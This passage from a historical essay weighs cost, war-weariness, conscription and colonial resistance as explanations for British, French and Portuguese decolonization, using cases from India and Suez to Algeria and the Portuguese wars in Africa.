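Ministers may also have considered future costs. Raising public spending per head in the colonies to the level in France would have required transfers 17 to 200 times as large as the actual ones, according to DIAL's *Un empire à bas coût ?* (2026), a summary of research by Cogneau and colleagues. A government that expected its African subjects to demand equal treatment could have had good financial reasons to leave a colony that had cost it almost nothing. Historians cannot confirm this from budgets, because France never funded equal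 treatment.

Beliefs about the cost of empire could also differ from recorded spending. The journalist Raymond Cartier campaigned against colonial spending in the 1950s, when civil subsidies to the empire were less than 1 per cent of French GDP.

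## Records of decisions: Britain

Between 18 and 21 February 1947, Clement Attlee's Labour government announced that it would refer Palestine to the United Nations, promised to leave India by June 1948, and told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. Coal had run short that winter and power cuts had closed factories. Britain was living on an American loan of $3.75 billion and owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies. Ministers' letters and committee papers suggest that lack of money had very different effects in different parts of the empire, and that it does not alone explain why Britain left India.

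### 1947: out of India, further into Africa

In India, the government was short of people as well as money. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned in 1946 that Britain could govern the country for only about another eighteen months. When the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, objected to setting a date for leaving, Attlee replied in January 1947 that Britain had always governed India through Indians. Even if he could find the men, he argued, a few hundred British officials could not run the country against the opposition of its whole political class.

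The sterling crisis came too late to explain Britain's decision to leave India. Britain made the pound convertible into dollars in July 1947, as the loan agreement required, but lost dollars so fast that it suspended convertibility on 20 August, five days after Indian independence.

The opposition Attlee described had been growing for decades. *Myths of continuity and European exceptionalism*, a history of Britain's retreat from India, describes how British concessions kept falling behind Indian demands. Britain promised gradual progress towards "responsible government" in 1917, and in 1919 gave Indians a share of power in the provinces while keeping control of defence, finance and foreign relations. Troops massacred peaceful demonstrators at Amritsar the same year, and Gandhi began mass campaigns of non-cooperation in 1920. In 1929 the viceroy finally held out the prospect of the self-government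 that Canada and Australia enjoyed, but by then the Indian National Congress wanted complete independence.

These campaigns may have reduced India's value to Britain as well as raising the cost of holding it. Sales of British cloth there fell from 1,248 million yards in 1929 to 376 million in 1931. Many people in Britain blamed the Congress boycott of foreign textiles, although the Depression and Japanese competition also contributed.

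Palestine is a better example of war-weariness. Britain had about 100,000 troops there, many of them conscripts, facing a Jewish insurgency. In August 1947 the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, urged Attlee to bring them home, complaining that Palestine took men and money, had no real strategic value, and exposed young soldiers to abominable experiences for no good purpose. The Cabinet decided in September to leave. Britain had also failed to find a settlement that both Arabs and Jews would accept, so staying would have meant policing their conflict indefinitely.

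The same ministers were expanding their efforts in Africa. *The Labour Government*, a collection of official documents, includes Cabinet memoranda from June 1947 on developing colonial resources and producing more food and raw materials in the colonies. Another memorandum, dated 23 August, three days after the government abandoned sterling convertibility, dealt with producing goods that would earn dollars. Britain sent out so many specialists in farming, health and engineering that the historians Anthony Low and John Lonsdale called it a "second colonial occupation".

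This counts against the idea that Britain steadily lost the will to rule after 1945. The dollar shortage made Palestine harder to afford, but it made African cocoa and copper more valuable. Ministers did not foresee that the policy's new experts would help nationalist parties find supporters by interfering in the lives of peasant farmers far more than earlier officials had.

### Suez and the price of an ally's disapproval

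Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that Israel would attack Egypt and they would then intervene, supposedly to protect shipping. Their troops landed in early November, and the Egyptian army had little chance of driving them out. The United States opposed the operation and refused to give Britain financial help until it agreed to withdraw.

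Britain had a current account surplus throughout 1956 and 1957, according to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, an article published by the IMF (2001). But investors doubted that the pound could keep its fixed value against the dollar, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollar reserves defending it. By December Britain was in real danger of having to devalue the pound or let it float. France, which had arranged its own credit from the IMF before the invasion, was under less financial pressure and more willing to go on.

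British troops left Egypt before Christmas, and the IMF approved the credit Britain needed. War-weariness does not explain the withdrawal, because the fighting had lasted only about a week, and the British army had not been defeated. The United States had made the operation too expensive by endangering sterling, which ministers valued more than the canal. The Dutch had faced similar pressure over Marshall aid in 1949, but they had been fighting a long war in Indonesia, whereas at Suez the pressure worked almost at once.

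Suez explains less about the end of British rule in Africa. Peden (2012), in *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power*, argues that the crisis only confirmed a dependence on the United States that the Treasury already understood. Even after the crisis, the departments in charge of foreign and colonial policy were slow to accept a smaller world role. They began to do so in 1959 because the Treasury argued that high defence spending was harming the economy, and because Britain's population was growing more slowly than those of its larger rivals.

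### Macmillan's profit and loss account

Harold Macmillan, who had been Chancellor during the Suez crisis, became Prime Minister in January 1957. That month he asked for "something like a profit and loss account for each of our Colonial possessions". He wanted to know whether Britain would gain or lose financially if each colony left, and then to weigh this against politics and strategy. He also asked which colonies would soon be ready for independence, or would demand it too insistently for Britain to refuse. The document that best supports an explanation based on cost therefore also shows Macmillan considering resistance.

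The essay *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* (2022) quotes officials who concluded that economic considerations tended to be "evenly matched" and were unlikely to decide whether a territory should become independent. But they thought it would be more dangerous to hold on to a country for selfish reasons once it was ready for independence than to negotiate in a friendly atmosphere, as Britain had done with Ghana and Malaya.

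The balance was close partly because the colonies cost the Treasury little directly. In 1956–57 the government's net spending on them was £47.3 million, including £1.4 million for the Colonial Office, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard 1957). The defence budget was about £1.5 billion, more than thirty times as much. In principle, Britain could save far more by cutting its forces than by giving up colonies. But those forces also protected oil supplies and trade, so leaving a colony did not guarantee a saving.

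Officials were not seeking to withdraw from the empire. Finlayson (2002), in *The Cabinet Committee System and the Development of British Colonial Policy, 1951-1964*, quotes their report of September 1957, in which they warned that Britain would gain no credit by launching "immature, unstable and impoverished units". In a wider review the following year, officials recommended spending somewhat more overseas and, if resources had to be shifted, cutting civil spending at home. Macmillan chaired the ministers' discussion and did not object. Only the Chancellor, Derick Heathcoat Amory, complained that Britain was trying to do too much in too many directions.

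The British government seems to have kept its resolve in 1954, although it had good reason to doubt its control over events. In January officials wrote in a paper that progress towards independence "cannot now be halted or reversed", and that its pace would depend mainly on nationalist feeling. The paper reached the Cabinet in December as an appendix to a ministerial report. Churchill, then Prime Minister, concluded that ministers did not need to decide anything yet.

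Finlayson's account of the two reports makes it possible to compare what officials expected with what happened.

| Territory | Forecast in 1954, for the next 10–20 years | Forecast in 1957, for the next 10 years | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Independence | Independence | 1960 |
| Cyprus | Internal self-government at most | More internal self-government | 1960 |
| Tanganyika | Uncertain | More internal self-government | 1961 |
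| Uganda | Uncertain | More internal self-government, with possible pressure for independence by 1967 | 1962 |
| Kenya | Uncertain | More internal self-government | 1963 |

British officials' poor forecasts of the dates of independence suggest that Britain was not carrying out a plan to rid itself of expensive colonies. Finlayson criticises the 1957 report for ignoring how one colony's progress affected its neighbours. African leaders could hardly ask for less than politicians across the border had already won.

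### 1959 to 1961: scandal, an election and a smaller army

On 3 March 1959, guards at the Hola detention camp in Kenya beat eleven prisoners to death. The authorities at first blamed the deaths on drinking water. On the same day the governor of Nyasaland, now Malawi, declared a state of emergency to suppress the local nationalist party, and 51 Africans died during the disturbances and arrests. The government appointed a judge, Lord Devlin, to investigate, and he reported in July that Nyasaland was, for the time being, a police state.

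The government rejected much of Devlin's report and survived debates on both scandals that month. It then increased its majority in the October general election. Voters had therefore not forced Macmillan to leave Africa, but the scandals had shown his ministers what they might have to defend in Parliament if Britain stayed.

The election gave Macmillan more freedom to act. Hyam and Louis (2000) write in *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964* that officials rebuffed his initiative in 1957 and that any hope of moving faster then had to wait two years. After his victory, the empire unravelled almost at once. He appointed Iain Macleod as Colonial Secretary, and early in 1960 Macleod persuaded a conference on Kenya to accept an African majority in the legislature.

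Macleod later agreed that he had deliberately sped up the move towards independence, and said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. He was defending his record, so his statement does not prove what his motives were at the time. But Goldsworthy's *Colonial Affairs in British Politics, 1945-1959* (1968) also explains the new pace largely as a response to the experiences of the previous fifteen years, including the rise of more assertive nationalist movements.

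In April 1957 the British government announced that it would stop calling men up for National Service, its peacetime conscription, at the end of 1960. It planned to reduce the armed forces from about 690,000 to 375,000. That was fewer than France had in Algeria alone, so Britain could not have fought a war on that scale without bringing back conscription.

The government decided to end conscription before Hola and Devlin, when ministers still intended to rule much of Africa for years. In Finlayson's account, it cut its forces mainly to save money, before it had reconsidered Britain's aims in the world. The cuts made it much harder to keep ruling those territories if a large revolt broke out.

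### Why victory in Malaya and Kenya did not lead to staying

Malaya and Kenya are the best tests of whether Britain left because it lost resolve, since it defeated an armed revolt in both. In Malaya, communist guerrillas began fighting in 1948 and drew most of their support from the Chinese minority. The British moved about half a million people into guarded villages and cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits. Few guerrillas were still fighting when Malaya became independent in August 1957, and the state of emergency ended in 1960.

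Kenya's Mau Mau revolt began in 1952, mostly among the Kikuyu, who had lost land to white settlers. By the end of 1956 the army had broken the rebel forces. The authorities had killed more than 11,000 suspected rebels by the official count, hanged more than a thousand people, and detained tens of thousands. Kenya became independent in December 1963.

In Malaya, the promise of independence had helped to win the war. Britain offered Malayans self-government if they rejected communism, and a coalition of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties won the 1955 elections on a programme of early independence. If Britain had stayed on after its victory, it would have risked turning these allies into opponents. Britain could also leave on good terms, because the new government signed a defence agreement that let British forces remain.

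Cost alone does not explain Britain's withdrawal from Malaya. Malayan rubber and tin were among the empire's best sources of dollars, so a government concerned only with profit would have wanted to leave Malaya last. Britain probably expected to keep much of the benefit without governing the country, which required a friendly successor government.

Defeating Mau Mau did not settle the dispute over land in Kenya, and the Africans who had helped the colonial government expected something in return. In 1957 Africans elected their own members to the legislature for the first time, and these politicians used strictly legal methods to demand majority rule. The government could not treat them all as guerrillas, and the deaths at Hola had discredited the detention system it had used to suppress Mau Mau.

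Kenya also still had strategic value. As late as June 1959, officials wanted to keep troops there that they could send quickly to the Persian Gulf. But they recognised that friendly African governments might serve British interests better than bases those governments resented.

Unlike the patient ruler in the earlier example, Britain could not expect victory in Malaya or Kenya to make the colony easy to hold again. To stay in Malaya, it would have had to break a promise to its allies, and to stay in Kenya, it would have had to suppress a broader and more respectable movement than Mau Mau.

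These cases are strong evidence against military defeat as an explanation, but they don't show much war-weariness either. Fighting in Kenya had largely stopped seven years before independence. Ministers seem to have been more afraid of another war than tired of the last one, and they had reason to be, because Africans had already fought one.

### Improvisation, influence and resistance

John Darwin sees in these records an improvised retreat in which governments kept trying to preserve British power by new means, misjudged the results, and then had to give up more than they had intended. The failed forecasts support this view. Finlayson likewise concludes that Britain had no planned process of decolonization.

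*The Imperialism of Decolonization* (1994), by William Roger Louis and Ronald Robinson, argues instead that Britain exchanged formal rule for influence, with American support, because it could protect its trade and strategic interests more cheaply through friendly independent states. On this view, an empire that gives up a colony may be changing its methods rather than losing its will. The Malayan defence agreement is a good example. In 1957 officials also wanted to use Britain's remaining time in each colony to spread British standards and methods of business through "the whole life of the territory".

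The two readings can be combined, because a government can want to keep its influence without knowing how fast events will force it to move. The harder question for Louis and Robinson is how much influence Britain kept. Officials who hoped for friendly successors did not always get them, and they may have taken comfort in describing some losses as continued influence.

Historians who put colonial resistance first can accept much of this too, since resistance had made formal rule expensive. The officials' paper of 1954 supports them, since it treats the strength of nationalism as the main influence on the timetable. Resistance also helps explain withdrawal from quiet colonies, because a revolt in Kenya or mass protests in India could change what Britain expected to face elsewhere. It explains some withdrawals less well, including the last retreat from Asia and the Gulf.

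### Leaving east of Suez

Aden, in southern Arabia, was a British colony and the main base for protecting oil supplies in the Gulf. In 1962 officials thought Britain's defence needs ruled out independence there before 1970. By 1964 they were warning that staying might bring subversion, sabotage and strained relations with Arab countries, while a forced departure would damage British prestige. Finlayson thinks ministers were complacent in assuming that a new constitution and the money the base brought in would keep the population on their side.

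A catalogue entry in AGDA's *Papers 15-51* (1966) records that by early 1966 a Cabinet committee was considering whether Britain's duty to defend the territory should end at independence. In February the government announced that it would give up the base. This left its local allies without a protector and gave their opponents strong reason to keep fighting. British troops left in November 1967, and the insurgents of the National Liberation Front took power. This was perhaps the closest of these withdrawals to an eviction, although Britain could have sent more troops.

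Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 eleven days before the last soldiers left Aden, but the wider retreat from Asia was already planned. Jones and Young show in *Polaris, East of Suez* that the government had announced large withdrawals in July. It planned to leave Singapore and Malaysia by the mid-1970s. In January 1968 it brought the date forward to the end of 1971 and included the Gulf.

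Not all ministers had been preparing to abandon the region. In May 1967 the Defence Secretary, Healey (1967), in *Memorandum by the British Secretary of State for Defence on defence expenditure*, was still examining the consequences of sending nuclear-armed submarines east of Suez. The Treasury wanted Britain to do less. *Britain's crisis of confidence*, a thesis on Whitehall's planning between 1959 and 1968, describes the Treasury's earlier attempt to end Britain's role in the Middle East as a losing battle. Devaluation helped the Treasury win an argument it had been making for years.

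In January 1968 the government also cut popular spending at home, bringing back prescription charges and postponing the rise in the school leaving age. Labour MPs would have found these cuts even harder to accept if the government had kept its bases in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. This was the choice between guns and welfare that Mack described, although Britain was not fighting a major war in either region.

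The United States had made clear that it wanted Britain to stay in Southeast Asia, but it could not change the decision to give up the bases as it had changed British policy at Suez. In 1956 the British government had needed dollars within weeks to defend the pound, whereas by January 1968 it had already devalued and was looking for lasting savings. In discussing Saki Dockrill's history of the withdrawal, Young also stresses that Harold Wilson's government was by then set on joining the European Economic Community.

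The Gulf is the hardest case for an explanation based on either resistance or money. Its rulers did not want the British to go. After Britain announced its withdrawal in January 1968, the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for the troops, but Healey refused, saying that British soldiers were not mercenaries. The sums were small relative to the defence budget. If the government had only wanted to save money, it could have taken the offer seriously. It seems to have decided that Britain should no longer have this role, even if somebody else would pay for it.

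## Records of decisions: France in Indochina and Algeria

France fought two large colonial wars, while Britain kept most of its own small. The wars in Indochina, from December 1946 to July 1954, and Algeria, from November 1954 to March 1962, each lasted about seven and a half years and ended in withdrawal. No conscripts from France fought in Indochina, but more than a million served in and around Algeria. France's army had the upper hand when France left Algeria, whereas the withdrawal from Indochina followed defeat in a major battle.

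### Dien Bien Phu

The expeditionary force in Indochina consisted of French regulars, the Foreign Legion, North and West African troops and local recruits. In November 1953 its commander, General Henri Navarre, dropped paratroopers into Dien Bien Phu, a valley near the border with Laos. He hoped to block the route into Laos and tempt the Viet Minh into attacking a fortified position. He did not expect them to drag heavy guns over the mountains. The assault began on 13 March 1954, and within about two weeks Viet Minh artillery had closed the airstrip, so the garrison depended on parachuted supplies. The garrison fell on 7 May, and the Viet Minh took some 10,000 prisoners, most of whom never returned.

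The French government was already looking for a way out of the war. In February, before the assault, it had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to discuss Indochina at a conference in Geneva, and those talks opened the day after the garrison fell. The defeat worsened the terms France could hope for and helped bring down Joseph Laniel's government in June. The new Prime Minister, Pierre Mendès France, promised to resign if he had no ceasefire by 20 July. He also warned the National Assembly that, before resigning, he would ask it to let him send conscripts to Indochina.

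He got his ceasefire within hours of the deadline. Conscription mattered even in this war, because fighting on would have forced deputies to vote for it. This fits Mack's view that Dien Bien Phu destroyed the government's ability to raise more men. But weariness at home is only part of the explanation, since deputies could probably have put off the choice for some time if the Viet Minh had lost the battle.

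The defeat also led France to reconsider its policy elsewhere in the empire. According to a French text from the period in the archive of CVCE (2015), a research centre on European history, the old policy in Tunisia was no longer enough after Dien Bien Phu and Geneva, because armed rebels there were finding more and more accomplices. Mendès France flew to Tunis that summer and offered internal self-government. The FLN began its war in Algeria on 1 November.

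### Why the two wars cannot isolate conscription

| | Indochina | Algeria |
|---|---|---|
| Peak French strength | Nearly 200,000 | Up to 500,000 |
| Conscripts from France | None | Over a million |
| Deaths among French forces | 75,000–95,000, about 20,000 of them from metropolitan France | 23,000–28,000 |
| Deaths on the other side | 175,000–300,000 Viet Minh soldiers, and many civilians | 250,000–400,000 Algerians |

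The Indochina figures are the ranges military historians usually give. In *Journée nationale d'hommage aux morts pour la France pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, the Ministère des Armées counts 1,343,000 conscripts and recalled reservists, 405,000 regulars and nearly 200,000 auxiliaries for North Africa as a whole. In *Question écrite n° 25056* (1999), the deputy Thierry Mariani cited the defence ministry's figure of 23,196 soldiers killed in Algeria. Nouvel Hay's *Journée nationale des victimes de la guerre et des combats au Maghreb* (2019) gives 27,500 soldiers killed and about a thousand missing, and 2,788 French civilians killed before the ceasefire.

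The number of Algerian deaths is much less certain. Charles de Gaulle, the French president for the last years of the war, spoke of 145,000 in November 1959 and 200,000 a year later. Nouvel Hay reports that the historian Xavier Yacono later estimated about 250,000 deaths, and the historian Guy Pervillé 300,000 to 400,000. The Algerian government's figure of 1.5 million is far higher. Even by Yacono's estimate, about ten Algerians died for every French soldier.

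France sent conscripts to Algeria but not to Indochina, yet it held on for about as long in both, which suggests that conscription does not quickly wear down a country's resolve. The war in Algeria did cause far more upheaval at home, although at least as many soldiers from metropolitan France had probably died in Indochina. Conscription may explain the greater upheaval, because it spread the risk over many more families.

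The two wars differed in too many other ways to allow a firm conclusion. About a million Europeans lived in Algeria, and French law treated it as part of France. By the end, the United States was paying for most of the war in Indochina, while France had to pay for the war in Algeria on its own. The Viet Minh had regular divisions and Chinese artillery, whereas the FLN could not take a major French base. The wars were also connected, since many officers who had lost in Indochina were determined not to lose again.

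France's use of conscripts depended partly on how much it valued the territory. Governments found it easier to send conscripts to Algeria because they could say they were defending France. Comparing the wars in Indochina and Algeria would therefore mix the effect of the draft with that of the higher stakes in Algeria, even if everything else had been equal.

### Reservists, special powers and torture

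In August 1955, after an FLN uprising around Constantine, Prime Minister Edgar Faure recalled 60,000 men who had finished their military service and kept another 180,000 in uniform. His successor, Guy Mollet, ordered a larger recall in April 1956. Many of the men were 22 or 23, with jobs, wives and children.

Some of the recalled men refused to board trains, pulled the alarm signals or damaged the carriages. Newspapers counted 18 protests in streets and stations in 1955 and 76 in 1956, according to *Mémoire vivante* (2023), from the Institut CGT d'histoire sociale du Finistère, a trade-union history institute in Brittany. Police reports describe one train reaching Brest almost five hours late. But 400 men left nearby Quimper on 30 May 1956 with little trouble. The institute had good reason to play up the protests, because its union had campaigned against the recall, yet it calls the idea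 of a mass uprising a myth.

French deaths did not automatically turn people against the war either. On 18 May 1956 the FLN wiped out a unit of recalled reservists near Palestro, killing about twenty. The institute thinks the ambush stirred up warlike feeling in France, where most people had been indifferent to Algeria or had wanted the army to crush the rebellion quickly.

Mollet had come to power in January 1956 at the head of a coalition that promised peace. The year before, he had called the war "imbecile" and a dead end, according to a text in the Social History Portal. When he visited Algiers in February, settlers pelted him with tomatoes and he dropped his choice of governor. In March the National Assembly, with Communist support, voted him special powers to govern Algeria by decree, and he used them to escalate the war. His early doubts evidently mattered less than the trouble that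 settlers and their allies could cause if he made concessions.

In January 1957 the authorities in Algiers handed police powers to Massu's paratroopers, who tortured prisoners systematically. General Jacques Pâris de Bollardière asked to give up his command in protest and spent sixty days under arrest for publicly supporting the critics. In February 1958 the journalist Henri Alleg published an account of his own torture, and the government soon seized the book. By September 1960 a group of 121 writers, academics and artists was defending the right to refuse service. According to the literary historian Henri Béhar, they argued in their manifesto that the army had acquired a political role and was using torture, so refusing to take up arms had become a moral duty.

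This resembles Merom's sequence of atrocity, censorship and alarm about democracy, although the war continued for four years after Alleg's book was published. Moral criticism made the war harder to defend but did not force any government to end it.

People who wanted to fight harder in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958. In February French aircraft bombed Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a Tunisian village from which the FLN had fired on a French plane. The United States and Britain offered to mediate, and the French government lost its majority in April after accepting their help. Fearing that the next government would negotiate with the FLN, a crowd in Algiers seized the government building on 13 May, and Massu announced a committee of public safety. Pressure from the army brought de Gaulle back to power on 1 June. By October France had a new constitution with a much stronger president.

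Part of the French state was therefore still determined to keep Algeria. After 1958, any leader who wanted to leave had to worry about an army that had just helped change the regime.

### Challe's offensive and the speech of September 1959

On 4 June 1958, de Gaulle told a crowd in Algiers that everybody in Algeria was fully French, with the same rights and duties (de Gaulle, 1958, *Discours de Charles de Gaulle (Alger, 4 juin 1958)*). Fifteen months later, he announced that Algerians could choose to separate from France.

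Military defeat did not force him to do this. From February 1959 the army's new commander, General Maurice Challe, covered the country with garrisons, sent mobile reserves to break up guerrilla units one region at a time, and relied on fortified borders to keep out the FLN troops in Tunisia. According to a left-wing article of April 1961 from the archive of Institut Tribune Socialiste (1961), Challe declared in the spring of 1959 that military victory was only months away.

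French military intelligence put the number of guerrillas inside Algeria at 20,000 in 1958 and 15,200 in March 1962, according to AASSDN's *L'Algérie du président Tebboune*, a polemical text from an association of former French secret-service members. The text gives another 32,000 for the FLN's forces in Tunisia and Morocco. If these figures are roughly right, France vastly outnumbered the FLN and had weakened it without destroying it. The army could hold Algeria but could not tell the government how long it would have to keep fighting.

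In his broadcast of 16 September 1959, de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice between "secession", becoming completely French, and governing themselves in close union with France, the option he plainly preferred. Algerians would vote within four years of "pacification". FLN representatives in Cairo refused a ceasefire without negotiations, according to Papers Past's *New Plan for Algeria*, a news report from the following day.

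Durez (2021), in *De Gaulle et l'Algérie*, argues that de Gaulle first tried to make the war easier to win diplomatically and changed course when he failed. In September 1958 de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States jointly direct Western strategy worldwide. Durez, drawing on the historians Irwin Wall and Matthew Connelly, sees this largely as an attempt to get American support in North Africa. In December the United States abstained on a United Nations resolution hostile to French policy, although Paris had wanted it to vote against the resolution. Early in 1959 de Gaulle withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command to put more pressure on Washington.

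Eisenhower did not give way. In August he told his National Security Council that de Gaulle was trying to force the United States to support him over Algeria, and he compared this to Soviet blackmail over Berlin. The French threat was weak because France needed American protection in Europe, where it had only four divisions, compared with sixteen in Algeria.

France's plans for the rest of Africa were also in trouble. De Gaulle had created a French Community that gave the sub-Saharan colonies autonomy, but by mid-1959 several of their leaders wanted more. Durez thinks the Algerian war was endangering France's relations with them, so France risked reducing its influence in a dozen other territories by trying to preserve it in Algeria.

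De Gaulle could make this change without asking parliament first. In a later debate in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that something strange had happened on 16 September that the constitution did not provide for. In 1954 Mendès France would have needed deputies to approve sending conscripts, but by 1959 de Gaulle's own opinions mattered far more.

### Cartier, Europe and the bomb

Some people who turned against the empire had no particular sympathy for the FLN. After a tour of French Africa, the journalist Raymond Cartier argued in a 1956 series for *Paris Match* that the colonies cost France more than they returned. He wrote that the money spent on African roads, schools and hospitals could have modernized France, and that Africans would demand independence anyway. He pointed to the Netherlands, which had become more prosperous after losing Indonesia.

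Cartier wrote mainly about sub-Saharan Africa, where the direct cost was small, but he gave conservatives a patriotic reason to leave. Durez, following the historian Jean-Claude Azéma, lists the "Cartierist" right among the main opponents of French rule in Algeria, along with the left, students, left-wing Christians and part of the press.

De Gaulle said at a press conference in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in and that decolonization was in France's interest. By then he was preparing to negotiate with the FLN and needed to justify the talks, so his remarks are better evidence of what he thought would persuade voters than of why he had changed course in 1959.

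Europe offered French business a growing alternative to colonial markets, especially after France and five neighbours signed the treaty creating the Common Market in March 1957. Marseille's trade figures suggest that older industries such as cotton depended on colonial customers much more than modern ones did. But few people in 1957 thought France had to choose between Europe and its empire. That January, *L'association des pays d'outre-mer au marché commun* (1957), in the Bulletin du Centre international d'informations, argued that bringing the overseas territories into the market would reconcile French unity with their development. The European market made it easier for some firms to imagine doing without the empire, but this does not show that business leaders pushed de Gaulle to leave Algeria.

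De Gaulle's military ambitions give a more direct motive. In November 1959 he told cadets that France must keep absolute control of its own defence (*Address given by Charles de Gaulle to the Saint-Cyr Military Academy*). He wanted nuclear weapons and a modern army, but most of the existing army was using infantry to chase guerrillas. France's European partners also wanted it to stop dispersing its forces outside Europe.

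De Gaulle's nuclear plans made a long land war less attractive to him, but they also gave France a good reason to keep the Algerian Sahara, where it tested its first bomb in February 1960. He tried for some time to keep that part of Algeria.

### The officers rebel and the conscripts refuse

In January 1960 de Gaulle recalled Massu for criticising his policy in a German newspaper, and settlers in Algiers put up barricades. Most military leaders and many ministers, including Prime Minister Michel Debré, advised patience or a compromise. De Gaulle refused to drop self-determination. But in March he reassured officers that he would negotiate only after a clear victory in the field. In November he said that an "Algerian Republic" would one day exist, and he then accepted direct talks with the FLN.

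On 22 April 1961 Challe and two other retired generals seized Algiers to prevent this. A fourth, Raoul Salan, arrived from Spain the next day. Force Publique's *Alger ne répond plus* (2023) prints the account of a gendarmerie officer in Algiers who believed that every Foreign Legion and paratroop unit had joined the revolt. Elsewhere, the officers were divided and the troops openly hostile to the rebels. Even in remote posts, conscripts followed events on transistor radios and could hear de Gaulle order them not to obey the generals.

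Rodionoff (2023), in *L'insoumission pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, describes how conscripts in some regiments locked up their officers or collectively refused orders. The putsch collapsed after four days. The generals had also hoped for American support, which never came.

Most of these men had not refused to fight the war. Rodionoff cites the historian Tramor Quemeneur's estimate of about 10,000 draft evaders, or between 3 and 5 per thousand men called up each year. Perhaps 800 of them were men of European origin opposing this particular war. Including other forms of disobedience, Quemeneur counts about 15,000 men, a little over 1 per cent of those deployed, according to New Lines Magazine's *The French Soldiers Who Disobeyed Orders in Algeria*. The low rate of refusal does not prove enthusiasm, since evaders faced prison and pressure from fathers and grandfathers who had served in the world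 wars.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute de Gaulle's change of policy to draft evasion. Among conscripts of European origin, there were about 1,500 cases in 1954 and 1,250 in 1955. The number then levelled off and fell slightly until 1960, then rose to 1,724 in 1961 and more than 2,000 in 1962. Rodionoff attributes the increase to growing protest in France and to the breakdown of discipline after the putsch, when the army stopped offensive operations for several months. Soldiers probably also saw less reason to risk their lives for a territory that France was about to leave. If so, the decision to withdraw caused much of the weariness.

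The conscripts had their greatest influence when they stopped their officers from reversing a decision de Gaulle had already made. The generals could not keep holding Algeria without them, and the putsch might have had a better chance with a professional army. Merom emphasizes a different effect, in which conscripts' families press the government to end a war.

Talks with the FLN opened at Évian in May 1961 and produced an agreement on 18 March 1962. The ceasefire began the next day. The FLN won independence for the whole of Algeria, including the Sahara. France could keep the naval base at Mers el-Kébir for fifteen years and its Saharan test sites for five. In a broadcast a week later, *Discours de Charles de Gaulle (Paris, 26 mars 1962)*, de Gaulle (1962) asked voters to approve the agreement, and a huge majority did. Conscripts still stationed in Algeria went on strike at intervals until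 early 1964, demanding to go home.

### Connelly's argument and its rivals

Connelly's *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) credits the Algerians' international campaign with much of this result. The FLN could not drive out the French army, so it took its case to the United Nations, the Arab states, the newly independent countries and the American press. In September 1958 it formed a provisional government that other states could recognize. Clancy-Smith's *The End of Empire and the Transnational System* (2012) summarizes one of Connelly's paradoxes, that France's bargaining position weakened as its army did better in the field. France also drew attention to the war by insisting that it was a purely internal matter.

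Connelly worked in American, French and British archives and in the papers of the FLN's provisional government, so he could compare the Algerians' aims with Western governments' fears. Clancy-Smith admires Connelly's book but is puzzled that its French publisher called the FLN's weapon "secret", since it was largely publicity.

Wall's account also rests on American and French diplomatic papers, but he concludes that de Gaulle tried to the end to keep French sovereignty in Algeria. He sees the speech of September 1959 as mainly a manoeuvre before the next United Nations debate. De Gaulle's memoirs present the same speech as the decisive turn in a deliberate policy, but de Gaulle had an obvious interest in appearing to have chosen a retreat that events had forced on him.

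Durez agrees that outside pressure prompted the speech, but thinks de Gaulle showed his commitment by refusing to retreat during the barricades. Most of the generals knew about the same pressure but drew a different conclusion. In August 1959 the chief of the defence staff, General Paul Ély, wrote that the rebellion "lives on hope" and would collapse within weeks if the United States supported France. He wanted to repair relations with Washington and stay in Algeria. International pressure left more than one option open, so de Gaulle's judgement has to be part of the explanation.

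One important piece of Durez's evidence is weaker than it looks. In his memoirs, Debré writes that de Gaulle told him on 10 August that France had to think of the United Nations and silence its critics. But Debré was a passionate defender of French Algeria, so de Gaulle had good reason to present the new policy to him as a diplomatic tactic, whatever else he was thinking. The American minutes are stronger evidence, because Eisenhower was not trying to win over the French right.

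Historians who emphasize public exhaustion rely on opinion polls, police reports on recalled reservists, and records of draft evasion and protest. Their case is weaker for 1959 than for the last two years of the war. Durez treats the army and settlers as the main domestic pressure and concludes that de Gaulle was responding only to pressure from abroad. But he notes that the public and most parties approved of the speech. This approval probably helped de Gaulle face down the barricades, even if it had not made him change his policy.

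All of these explanations depend on Algerian resistance. The FLN's diplomats had a cause to plead because the guerrillas kept fighting, and the war tied down the divisions that France lacked in Europe. Resistance also explains why de Gaulle conceded much more than he had offered. In December 1960, while he was visiting Algeria, crowds of Muslims carrying FLN flags filled the streets of Algiers, and soldiers and settlers killed more than a hundred people over several days. After that he could hardly expect to find other Algerian leaders who would accept the close union with France that he had preferred in 1959.

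## Records of decisions: Portugal

Portuguese captains rebelled in 1974 because their government would not leave Africa, unlike the French generals of 1961, who rebelled because theirs was preparing to leave Algeria. By 1974 Portugal had been fighting guerrillas in Angola for thirteen years, in Guinea-Bissau for eleven and in Mozambique for more than nine. Its forces there had grown from about 50,000 men in 1961 to 150,000 in 1973, according to *Ruch Kapitanów i geneza rewolucji portugalskiej (1973–1974)* (Skórzyński, 2025), a history of the officers' movement that ended the wars. Portugal had fewer than nine million people and was the poorest country in Western Europe.

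### How a dictatorship fought for thirteen years

António de Oliveira Salazar, prime minister from 1932, governed by decree, and parliament could not dismiss him. Censors checked newspapers before publication, and the political police, the PIDE, could imprison opponents without a court sentence. When General Humberto Delgado drew huge crowds as an opposition candidate for president in 1958, the authorities falsified the vote. PIDE agents murdered him in 1965. Marcelo Caetano took over in 1968, after Salazar had a stroke, and relaxed censorship a little. But in the 1969 election he kept opposition candidates off radio and television. These candidates wanted talks with the independence movements, and they won no seats.

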